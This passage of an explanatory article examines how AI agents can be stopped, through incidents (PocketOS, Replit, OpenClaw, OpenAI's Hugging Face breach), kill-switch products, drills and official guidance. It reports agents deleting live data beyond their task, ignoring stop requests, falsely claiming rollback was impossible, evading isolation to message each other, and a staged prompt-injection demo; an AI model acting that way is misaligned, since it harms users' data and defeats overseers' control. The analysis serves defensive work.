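Ten minutes is a quick response for a Friday afternoon. But even if Crane had been watching the screen with his finger on a stop button, he would have had nine seconds to read the request, work out that the ID belonged to the live volume, and press the button. Even then, ending the agent's program would not have cancelled the request, because Railway had already received it. The kill switches that security companies now sell have the same limit. An automatic shutdown would have had to recognise the request before it left the machine.

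Someone could in theory have stopped the agent earlier, while it was searching unrelated files for a token, though it had done no harm at that point. But people give routine tasks to agents to avoid having to watch them, so PocketOS needed protections that would work without anyone watching.

The simplest was a token that could not delete anything. Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had one. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. But he admits that Railway didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

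Those limits control where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment, so even one limited to that environment could probably have deleted the database. According to Abdelwahab, only Railway's sign-in system for third-party apps lets users grant detailed permissions. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. He could also have kept live tokens off the machine where the agent worked, since its task was in staging.

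Railway could have delayed the deletion. It already held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it erased those deleted through its API at once. A Railway employee had explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread from another customer who lost a volume on 13 April, apparently in the same way. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to its API and to backups, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports. With that delay, the agent's request would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have restored the volume the same afternoon.

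A delay protects data only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon. People notice a missing live database at once, but they may not open an archive until Monday, when it is too late to cancel the deletion. Railway emails customers a link for cancelling a scheduled deletion, according to its replies in *Cancel deletion of reattached postgres* (2026). The email helps with a weekend deletion if someone reads the mailbox before Monday.

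Delays can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon reported that deletions were failing, and had kept repeating them because the volumes stayed on the list. The requests had worked, but the volumes were still in the 48-hour wait before deletion. An agent could misread the list in the same way and try another way to delete the volumes, so the list should mark them as awaiting deletion.

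A separate backup would have limited the loss even with a powerful token and no delay before deletion. Suppose the rental companies together took 400 bookings a day. A three-month-old backup would be missing about 36,000 bookings, while one from the previous night would be missing 400 at most. Deleting the backup must also require a different credential that the agent can't access, or the agent could delete both copies.

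### The code freeze at Replit

A similar accident happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose AI agent builds software from typed instructions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code, and later found it had deleted the database. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

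The freeze was an instruction Lemkin had given the agent, according to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune describes it as a protective measure to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent could still write to the database, so the freeze depended on the agent following the instruction. To enforce it, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to make changes until Lemkin restored it.

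Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a freeze that would hold, and that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Separation also protects customers who never ask for a freeze, but it isn't enough by itself. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent found a token that worked outside it.

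Replit's agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. The rollback worked, according to his post in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue*. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand. Staff should ask the hosting company before giving up on a reversal, though an answer may take time, as Crane's 30-hour wait shows.

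### Four messages to an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Yue asked hers to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without her approval.

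Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she said her real inbox was big enough to trigger this and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The NCSC later warned about this kind of compression. Her explanation is plausible, since OpenClaw's documentation describes compaction in much the same way, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

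That explanation is also incomplete. Losing the order to wait would explain why the agent didn't ask for approval, but not why it went beyond suggestions, which were all Yue had asked for. The summary may have turned her request for suggestions into a request to tidy up. According to AIChief's *Meta AI researcher's inbox overrun by rogue agent*, she thought the agent might have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and told a questioner that she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

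The evidence for this account is Yue's own posts and screenshots. AIChief notes that the news site TechCrunch could not independently verify the events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. TechBriefly's headline says 200 emails were deleted, while Windows Central refers to hundreds.

The screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent running commands while Yue tried to stop it. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. She then ran to her Mac mini and ended the processes there. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, Yue decided to stop the system within about a minute of her first question, and she spent the rest of the time finding a way that worked.

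OpenClaw had a stop command, but it worked only with certain messages. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, includes the older rules. Under those rules, OpenClaw halted a run if the user sent "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The word had to be the entire message, and even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

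The change added longer phrases and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. It appeared in a test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison quoted Yue's posts. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also include "do not do that" in the list. Neither text mentions Yue, but the new phrases match her messages so closely that her case probably prompted them. The table compares her messages with both lists.

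| Time | Yue's message | Halts the run under the old list | Halts the run under the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing | No | No |
| 6:01 | Do not do that | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | Stop don't do anything | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | STOP OPENCLAW | No | Yes |

Nobody has published which version Yue was running. If that version used the old list, the single word "stop" would have halted the agent at 6:01.

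The new list still requires an exact match. "Please stop deleting my emails" isn't on it, so the program would treat that as an ordinary message. Exact matching keeps a message like "don't stop until you reach January" from halting the agent. But someone watching their emails disappear is unlikely to remember a list of approved phrases. The list also changes, and the version in OpenClaw's *FAQ* leaves out "wait", which used to work.

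### Asking an agent to stop and halting its program

When a message matches the list, OpenClaw's software ends the run, clears the session's queued messages and stops any sub-agents. This is a kill switch because it works regardless of what the model would have done next. A message that doesn't match goes to the model as more text to consider, so the agent might not stop.

A request to stop can fail in several ways. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, the software normally adds a new message the next time it calls the model. If the agent has just started a script that deletes old emails in a loop, the script may finish before the model receives the message. The model may also misunderstand the message, or receive it and carry on with the task. In tests, some models have not reliably complied with shutdown.

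Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's order not to run anything, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a critical bug in the software meant to enforce the restriction. An agent's reply that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has, and staff should check whether it is still sending requests.

OpenClaw's own stop command has limits too. The website AllThings.How explains that "/stop" ends the agent's current session, while a separate command, typed at the computer, stops the gateway, the program that runs the agent. It suggests checking that the gateway no longer responds, because a second copy may be running. Programs the agent has started in the background have to be ended separately. The FAQ advises asking the agent to end them, which again means relying on the agent.

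Yue avoided these problems by ending all the processes on the Mac mini. The machine-safety standard requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, but hers was available only when she was near the computer. She might have been able to cut off the agent from her phone by withdrawing its access in her email account's security settings. OpenClaw also has a setting, described in the FAQ, that makes any new message end the current run and start another. Her question at 6:00 would then have interrupted the deletions, but every harmless comment would have interrupted normal work too. The new run might also have started deleting again, since her original instruction would still have been missing.

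Yue would not have needed to stop the agent if it had been unable to delete emails. It only had to read them to suggest which ones to delete. A read-only credential would have enforced her instruction however much of the conversation the software summarised. Once she had approved the suggestions, she could have deleted the emails herself or given the agent permission to do so for an hour.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it was sorry and had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. Saving the rule in a file may keep it from being lost in a summary, but it works only if the model follows it. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the test inbox had worked for weeks. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not reveal the problem. A realistic test would have used a copy of a full inbox, and she could also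 have practised stopping the agent from her phone.

The damage may have been limited. A comment in one of the agent's commands described moving old emails to the trash, and email services usually let people restore messages from there for a while. The agent was also working through the inbox in steps, so a faster stop would have spared some of Yue's emails, though it would not have helped PocketOS.

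### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Yue happened to be watching when her agent went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how often people step in during normal work. The company used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with its models through its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API. The figures on interruptions cover only interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

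Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn is roughly the work it does in response to one message. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. They were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking every action in advance to stepping in when they see a problem.

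The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same study differently, reporting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubles, but that means going from two or three interruptions in 50 turns to four or five.

The figures are weak evidence about emergencies. People also interrupt Claude to give feedback or because they change their minds, so most interruptions may have nothing to do with harm. A turn without an interruption may have gone well, or nobody may have been watching. The data leave out agents that run unattended. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, and people who dislike the tool may stop using it early, so the rise may not come from learning alone. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in the results.

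People may find it harder to keep watching as agents work for longer. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to the summary *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Few people will read every command for 45 minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the summary *Measuring agent autonomy*. Asking is useful when the model detects its own uncertainty. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of asking.

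### Approval before irreversible actions

One answer is to make the agent wait for a person's approval, but people soon tire of approving everything. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a person spends 10 seconds on each, approvals take 50 minutes, and the person will probably stop reading the requests after the first hundred harmless ones. If the person has to approve only irreversible actions, and there are three of those, they can spend two minutes on each and finish in six. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code already let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions.

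Software outside the agent has to decide which actions need approval, because the agent may be wrong about what it is doing. The PocketOS agent, for example, wrote that it had expected to affect only staging. A simple rule would require approval for deletions of live data, payments above a set amount and changes to access rights. Delayed deletion shortens this list, because an action that a person can undo within 48 hours rarely needs approval beforehand.

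The person also has to know what they are approving. The agent's request contained only an ID for the volume. An employee who knew the agent was working in staging might well have approved "delete volume 3d2c42fb". A better message would identify the volume as the one holding the live database and name the service using it. Citigroup's trader overrode 711 warnings without scrolling down, so one clear message is better than a long list.

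Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is weak protection because an agent can do that too. Email fails if the agent can read the inbox, as Yue's could. A prompt on a phone the agent cannot access is safer.

The approval check also has to cover every route to the data. Railway's website already let customers review changes before they took effect, but the agent bypassed that review by sending its request straight to the API. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which has short-lived credentials and a fixed set of actions. An agent using it could still do damage, despite his claim that it cannot go rogue, because a fixed set of actions can include a harmful one and an agent that finds another token on the machine can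 bypass the connection.

Requiring approval in the API itself would close that gap, but it would also affect ordinary automated jobs, some of which may delete test volumes every night when nobody is there to approve. Railway could allow those deletions and hold any request to delete a live volume until its owner responds.

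## Kill switches sold to companies in 2026

In 2026 several software companies began selling tools that let security staff find an AI agent and stop it remotely. Summer Yue had only one agent to stop and knew which computer it was running on, but a large company may have hundreds, including some that employees installed without telling anyone.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November. It was immediately available to customers of Falcon Guardian, the company's product for monitoring AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. Chief executive George Kurtz said companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". He was exaggerating, since a competitor had demonstrated a kill switch on stage six months earlier and parts of CrowdStrike's were unfinished.

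### What CrowdStrike's switch could do at launch

According to CrowdStrike's launch announcement, the switch stops the agent, keeps it from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and removes its access to the customer's network. CrowdStrike says that an authorised administrator has to trigger the stop and that the software records every action in an audit trail. The switch builds on the Falcon sensor, a monitoring program that CrowdStrike's customers already have on their machines.

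According to the announcement, the first effect, the stop, works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway here carries traffic between agents and AI models, and the endpoint is the laptop or other computer where the agent runs. At launch, then, the switch could cut an agent off from its model but could not yet end the agent's program.

On its product page later that month, CrowdStrike described an even narrower kill switch. It cuts off "designated AI models and providers" at the gateway, and stopping agents by type is "coming soon". Suppose a company has one purchasing agent and 40 customer-service agents, all using the same model through the gateway. If an administrator cuts off the model because the purchasing agent has gone wrong, the customer-service agents stop too. Stopping agents by type would leave the customer-service agents running, but it would also stop any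 other purchasing agents of that type, even if they were working properly.

The table sets out what each function leaves running.

| Function | Status in November 2026 | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a model or provider at the gateway | Available | Scripts already running, and agents that reach a model by another route |
| Stop one type of agent at the gateway | Planned | The same |
| End the agent on its own computer | Planned | Copies on other computers |
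| Block it from starting again | In the launch announcement | Computers outside the chosen group |
| Remove its access to the company network | In the launch announcement | Work on the agent's own computer |

CrowdStrike built the switch quickly. At its September conference, company representative Shipley told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reported that the gateway was still in pre-beta on 1 September. Falcon Guardian could already shut down agents that the security team had not approved. That helps with an agent an employee has secretly installed, but not with an approved agent that starts making mistakes, which was the problem at PocketOS.

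NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, written in September, warned that much of the product's near-term value depended on features CrowdStrike had not shipped. The software covered agents on Windows and macOS. The ability to find agents on Linux machines and in the cloud was still "coming soon" in late November. Companies run a lot of their ordering and payment software on those systems.

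The switch's listed functions also do not include revoking an agent's credentials. CrowdStrike offers that through another product, Continuous Identity, which withdraws access when its monitoring software detects that an agent is misusing its permissions. A customer who buys only the kill switch may therefore stop an agent but leave its credentials valid.

### How ServiceNow and JetStream stop an agent

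ServiceNow, whose software runs internal company processes such as IT requests, takes away the agent's permissions instead. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which lists a company's agents, models and data and lets staff pause, redirect or stop any agent in a single action. Chief executive Bill McDermott introduced it in May with the story of a nine-second database deletion that closely matches the one at PocketOS.

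In the stage demonstration, an agent received a hidden instruction to ignore the pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and keep the change out of the log. When the presenter pressed the button, ServiceNow's software revoked the agent's permissions, traced what it had done in each system and opened a top-priority security incident. Staff need that trace to reverse the wrong prices. But ServiceNow had staged the attack, so the presenter knew which agent was at fault and when to press. The demonstration therefore left out the part of the stopping time spent noticing the fault and deciding to act.

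JetStream Security sells a switch that stops one agent while the others keep running. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* explains that each agent has its own access rights, recorded in a file JetStream calls a Blueprint, which also names the person responsible for the agent. The switch revokes only that agent's rights. JetStream suggests using it on agents that overspend as well as those taken over by an attacker, so it is more relevant to a faulty ordering process than a switch designed only for security would be.

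JetStream also calls the switch's actions reversible, meaning that staff can restore the agent's access. This makes them less afraid of stopping it needlessly, but it does not mean they can reverse the agent's purchases.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several other companies that sell similar controls. This comparison includes two of them.

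| Product | What the stop acts on | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Access to chosen models, and later the agent's program | An administrator |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | The agent's permissions | A person |
| JetStream AI Kill Switch | One agent's access rights | A person |
| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | The whole agent, or its access to particular tools and data | A person |
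| Trust3 AI Agent DOS | The agent | A person, or a security score that falls below a threshold |

Trust3's automatic version is a circuit breaker. It saves the time a person would take to decide, but it can catch only problems that affect the agent's security score. An agent that orders too many cans because of a wrong stock count might keep an excellent score throughout.

Almost everything known about how well these products work comes from the companies that sell them. CrowdStrike's announcement quotes an approving customer, Rick Orloff of Everpure, but gives no measured stopping time. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* claims that its switch halts an agent "in seconds". Buyers should ask for the time between pressing the button and the last request that any connected system accepts.

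### One stop and two sub-agents

That figure can be much more than a few seconds if an agent has delegated its work. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on a laptop and has started two sub-agents. One runs on the same laptop and orders bottles, while the other runs on a cloud server and orders cartons. At 14:00 the purchasing system issued a one-hour token that all three agents share. Their orders wait in a queue that the purchasing system sends to suppliers every half hour.

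At 14:10 the two sub-agents each begin placing a wrong $2,000 order every five minutes. An administrator notices and stops the main agent at 14:18, when four wrong orders are already in the queue. Ending a program does not always end the programs it started, so the bottle agent may keep running, and the carton agent is on a different machine. Both can place orders until the token expires at 15:00.

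| What the administrator stops at 14:18 | Wrong orders placed afterwards | Wrong orders sent to suppliers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent only | 16 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Everything on the laptop | 8 | 12 | $24,000 |
| Everything on the laptop, and the token after a 15-minute delay | 3 | 7 | $14,000 |
| Everything on the laptop, and the token at once | 0 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Everything on the laptop, the token at once, and the queue | 0 | 0 | $0 |

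The administrator acts at the same moment in every row. Pressing the button sooner would also save money, but only $4,000 for every five minutes. Holding the queue before 14:30 saves the last $8,000, and its only drawback is that it delays the good orders in the queue.

CrowdStrike's gateway stop would work fairly well here. If both sub-agents need the model to write each order and reach it through the gateway, cutting off the model stops them at once, wherever they run, and leaves only the four queued orders. The gateway stop fails if the carton agent has its own connection to the model or has already written a script that places the orders in a loop. Customers are still waiting for the function that ends the main agent on its laptop, which could work less well than the gateway stop.

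The 15-minute delay in the table is realistic. Microsoft Entra ID, a login service that many companies use, has a feature called continuous access evaluation, which tells participating services when an administrator has disabled an account. Microsoft warns that this can take up to 15 minutes. Without the feature, an ordinary access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's documentation. A 90-minute token issued just before the stop would let the carton agent place about 18 more orders, worth $36,000.

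Token expiry offers no protection if a sub-agent can request a new token when the old one runs out. The administrator also has to revoke the sub-agent's right to renew.

Revoking the shared token stops all three agents, but sharing it is a poor design because the purchasing system's log cannot show which agent placed which order. If each agent has its own credential, as JetStream's design requires, the administrator can stop one and leave the others running. But to stop the carton agent, the administrator must know it exists, so the company needs a record of which agent started which. It is better to make each sub-agent's credential depend on the main agent's, so that revoking the main credential cancels them all, while staff can still revoke a single sub-agent's.

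### What governments advise

Official advice supports several of these measures. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued joint guidance that warns about both weak points in the example: hidden chains of delegation and out-of-date permission decisions.

In its interim guidance of 20 August, Britain's NCSC put more weight on the agent's credentials and connections. If the manufacturer had followed the NCSC's advice on short-lived credentials and used ten-minute tokens that the sub-agents could not renew, the carton agent would have lost access by 14:28, after two more orders instead of eight. CrowdStrike's gateway can cut an agent's link to its model, which the NCSC also asks for. A company that buys the switch still has to shorten its tokens and decide which agent may use which system.

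On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should check that their monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. They should also have a policy for shutting down an agent if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, even if the agent is not visibly misbehaving.

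These practices are for organisations that train and test highly capable AI, so an ordinary manufacturer may find some of them excessive, but the rule about monitors is still worth adopting. If the program that monitors the purchasing agent crashes at midnight, the company will not notice wrong orders until morning, and holding the night's orders may be cheaper than sending them unmonitored.

### The stand-down drill

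Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing kill switches with a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell an agent to stop and then check that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. It recommends that organisations pass this test before they give agents access to their systems, particularly in national security and critical infrastructure.

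The article also mentions being sure that agents will "obey" an order to stop. Testing whether agents lose access is more useful than testing whether they obey, because a model may comply in a drill but not in an emergency.

Agents that work together need to be tested together in shutdown drills. In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal security tests, after agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how a purchasing agent is likely to behave. It does show why a drill that stops agents one at a time can miss problems. In the purchasing example, the system would pass a drill that tested only the main agent.

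Tsipursky's opinion article about broadband companies, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives the most practical version of the test, and the procedure would suit almost any business. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, with a message to a supplier and an account update still pending. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks, without relying on the agent's own dashboard, whether the pending actions stopped, the credentials failed, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

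Tsipursky adds a second test. Staff hide an instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise, such as a fake security policy requiring it to forward records to a strange address. This checks whether the agent treats the document as information or as an order. It is a good test, but it doesn't check whether staff can stop the agent.

A check made too soon after the stop can miss later orders. If the manufacturer ran a drill at 14:18 and looked at the laptop a minute later, it would find the main agent gone and might record a success. But the carton agent's next order would not appear until 14:20, and the queue would not go out until 14:30. The checker has to wait until the longest-lived token has expired and the queue has been released at least once more, then search the purchasing system's own log for any order placed after the stop.

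Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines the same failure in military logistics. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but a delegated agent keeps making changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. The article proposes that people must be able to interrupt a system within the time the task requires, which is a better standard than a fixed number of seconds. For the manufacturer, that time runs out at 14:30, when the queue leaves, so a stop that takes ten minutes meets the standard if the administrator triggers it by 14:20. The same stop would have been disastrously slow for a trading firm like Knight Capital.

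According to the article, operators should also show that they can continue essential work without the AI. A drill is a convenient test, since the purchasing staff will have to place a few orders by hand while the agent is off.

Passing one drill proves little if the fault is intermittent. Suppose a stop fails one time in ten, perhaps because the carton agent sometimes connects by another route. A single drill then has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a company would need 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few companies will run that many by hand, but they could automate most of the work on a test copy of the system and repeat the drills whenever somebody gives the agent a new tool.

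### How many companies could stop their agents

In Gravitee's October 2026 survey of 900 technology leaders, only 6% said they could revoke an agent's access everywhere within an hour. Gravitee sells software for managing agents' connections to other systems, so a low figure helps its business.

The word "everywhere" also makes the question demanding. A company that can cut an agent off from its bank and its customer database in a minute, but has forgotten one old reporting tool, would have to answer no, even though it is in a much better position than a company with no stop at all. But people were describing their own companies, and those who have never run a drill may believe that revocation works faster than it does, so the true figure could be lower than 6%.

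For some businesses, an hour is too long. The carton agent alone could place 12 wrong orders in that time, totaling $24,000. Even specialists who are watching for problems can take much of an hour to respond. During a July cyber evaluation in a test environment it had set up itself, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review.

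The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed public documentation for 30 widely used agents. It found no documented way to stop several agents that can act on their own. It also found that some business platforms only let customers stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The agents without documented stop controls may still have them, but an administrator dealing with a fault will look in the documentation, so in practice an undocumented control may be little better than none.

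A company can make its agents easier to shut off without buying anything. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each one an identity in the cloud service the company already uses. Staff can then revoke access with that service's controls. This is probably enough for a business with a dozen agents on one cloud platform. A company with agents on thousands of laptops and several clouds has a better reason to pay for a central switch.

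### Two objections to buying a kill switch

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks stopping an agent is the easy part. He told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what it did. The earlier cases mostly support him. The drinks maker's system kept ordering because nobody had noticed the fault, and Knight Capital's staff saw the trouble but did not know what was causing it.

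False alarms make the problem harder. Suppose one of a company's 500 agents has gone wrong. The company's detection software has a 95% chance of flagging the faulty agent and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. Only about one alarm in six will be real.

Whether staff should then stop at once depends on how much a needless stop costs. In the invoice example, if one alarm in six is real, stopping at once is justified when a needless stop costs $1,000, but nowhere near justified when it costs $10,000. A switch that halts a single agent, such as JetStream's, may therefore be worth using on a doubtful alarm, while one that cuts off a model for the whole company is not. Being able to stop only the suspect agent partly makes up for imprecise detection. This is the best answer to Parnes that I can see, though CrowdStrike has not given it.

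CrowdStrike sells detection along with the switch. Falcon Guardian compares an agent's actions with its assigned task and looks for attacks such as hidden instructions. In late November, the company still listed as "coming soon" a feature that would learn an agent's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. A customer would need that feature to catch an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. Even then, it could miss the drinks maker's fault at first, since larger orders are normal before a holiday.

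Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, objects to relying on the switch. In a post on 23 November, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compared it to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as their main protection. He wants companies to build systems that limit what can happen "regardless of what's running inside them", and to give an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

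AWS gives an example of this in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*. When an employee asks an agent for records, the database checks which department the employee belongs to and returns only that department's records, even if an attacker has persuaded the agent to ask for everything. Amazon sells the cloud services that enforce such limits, and CrowdStrike sells its switch, so neither is a neutral judge. The PocketOS case still supports Garman's view, because a token that could not delete data would have saved the database and a kill switch would not have.

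Kurtz had made his case three weeks earlier, so he was not replying directly to Garman. He compared the kill switch to a car's airbag, arguing that companies need a safeguard even when they have designed an AI system to work correctly. Garman could accept most of that, since his own car analogy also keeps the emergency brake. They differ over what a company should spend its money and attention on first. Kurtz says an off switch lets companies adopt agents faster. But a company that gives its agents wider permissions because it has bought a switch could easily end up less safe than before.

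Permissions cannot prevent every wrong order, however, because a purchasing agent has to be able to place orders. The purchasing manager can order $40,000 of cartons in a busy week, so an agent with the same permissions could do so by mistake. Garman's "significantly more constrained permissions" would have to include a spending limit. If the purchasing system had limited the agent and its sub-agents to a combined $10,000 an hour, it would have accepted five of the wrong orders and refused the rest until 15:10, an hour after the first. The administrator would have had until then to find the carton agent.

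## OpenAI's move from human-confirmed to automatic shutdown

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July. The company has since rewritten its rules on who stops a misbehaving model, how quickly they must act, and whether a person has to confirm the problem first.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents in a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took an affected service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In a letter to the company, the American congressman Casar (2026) complains that it let the tests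 continue after both alerts. His complaint is fair for the first alert, but after the second OpenAI interrupted the tests and then restarted them too soon.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, and in those five and a half hours the agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took until 23 July to shut down all the jobs using that family of models, and found one more version running on 29 July.

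### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI published its new procedure in August and wrote to two members of Congress about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply, written the same day, refers to a letter of 31 August. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), citing the letter, confirms that engineers were still developing the automatic shutdown.

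The procedure starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step), according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or destructive behaviour. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning in July, but it was not running them on the test that went wrong.

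OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a model could continue for an hour after the system first detected the problem.

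Under the new rule, staff can let a test continue after an alarm only if they have conclusive evidence that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. That alarm was genuine, so staff should have paused the test that day.

The pause applies to the activity that triggered the alert. In August, OpenAI was also developing tools to halt every job of a particular type across the company, and a way to end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

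OpenAI later replayed the July activity to its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident and knew what the monitors needed to find, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

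### The run that nobody stopped for two and a half hours

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitors detected the contact after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the contact.

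OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A partly automatic procedure can be slower than a manual one, because a reviewer who sees a run continuing may assume that the software classified the alarm as minor. An alert should show whether the run has stopped and, if it hasn't, who has to stop it and by when.

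OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitors had ranked too low in severity. The monitors treated some alerts as failed attempts because the agent had not found the information it was searching for, even though it had contacted outside services. A rule that applies only to the most severe alerts misses a serious problem that the system ranks lower.

### Control Room

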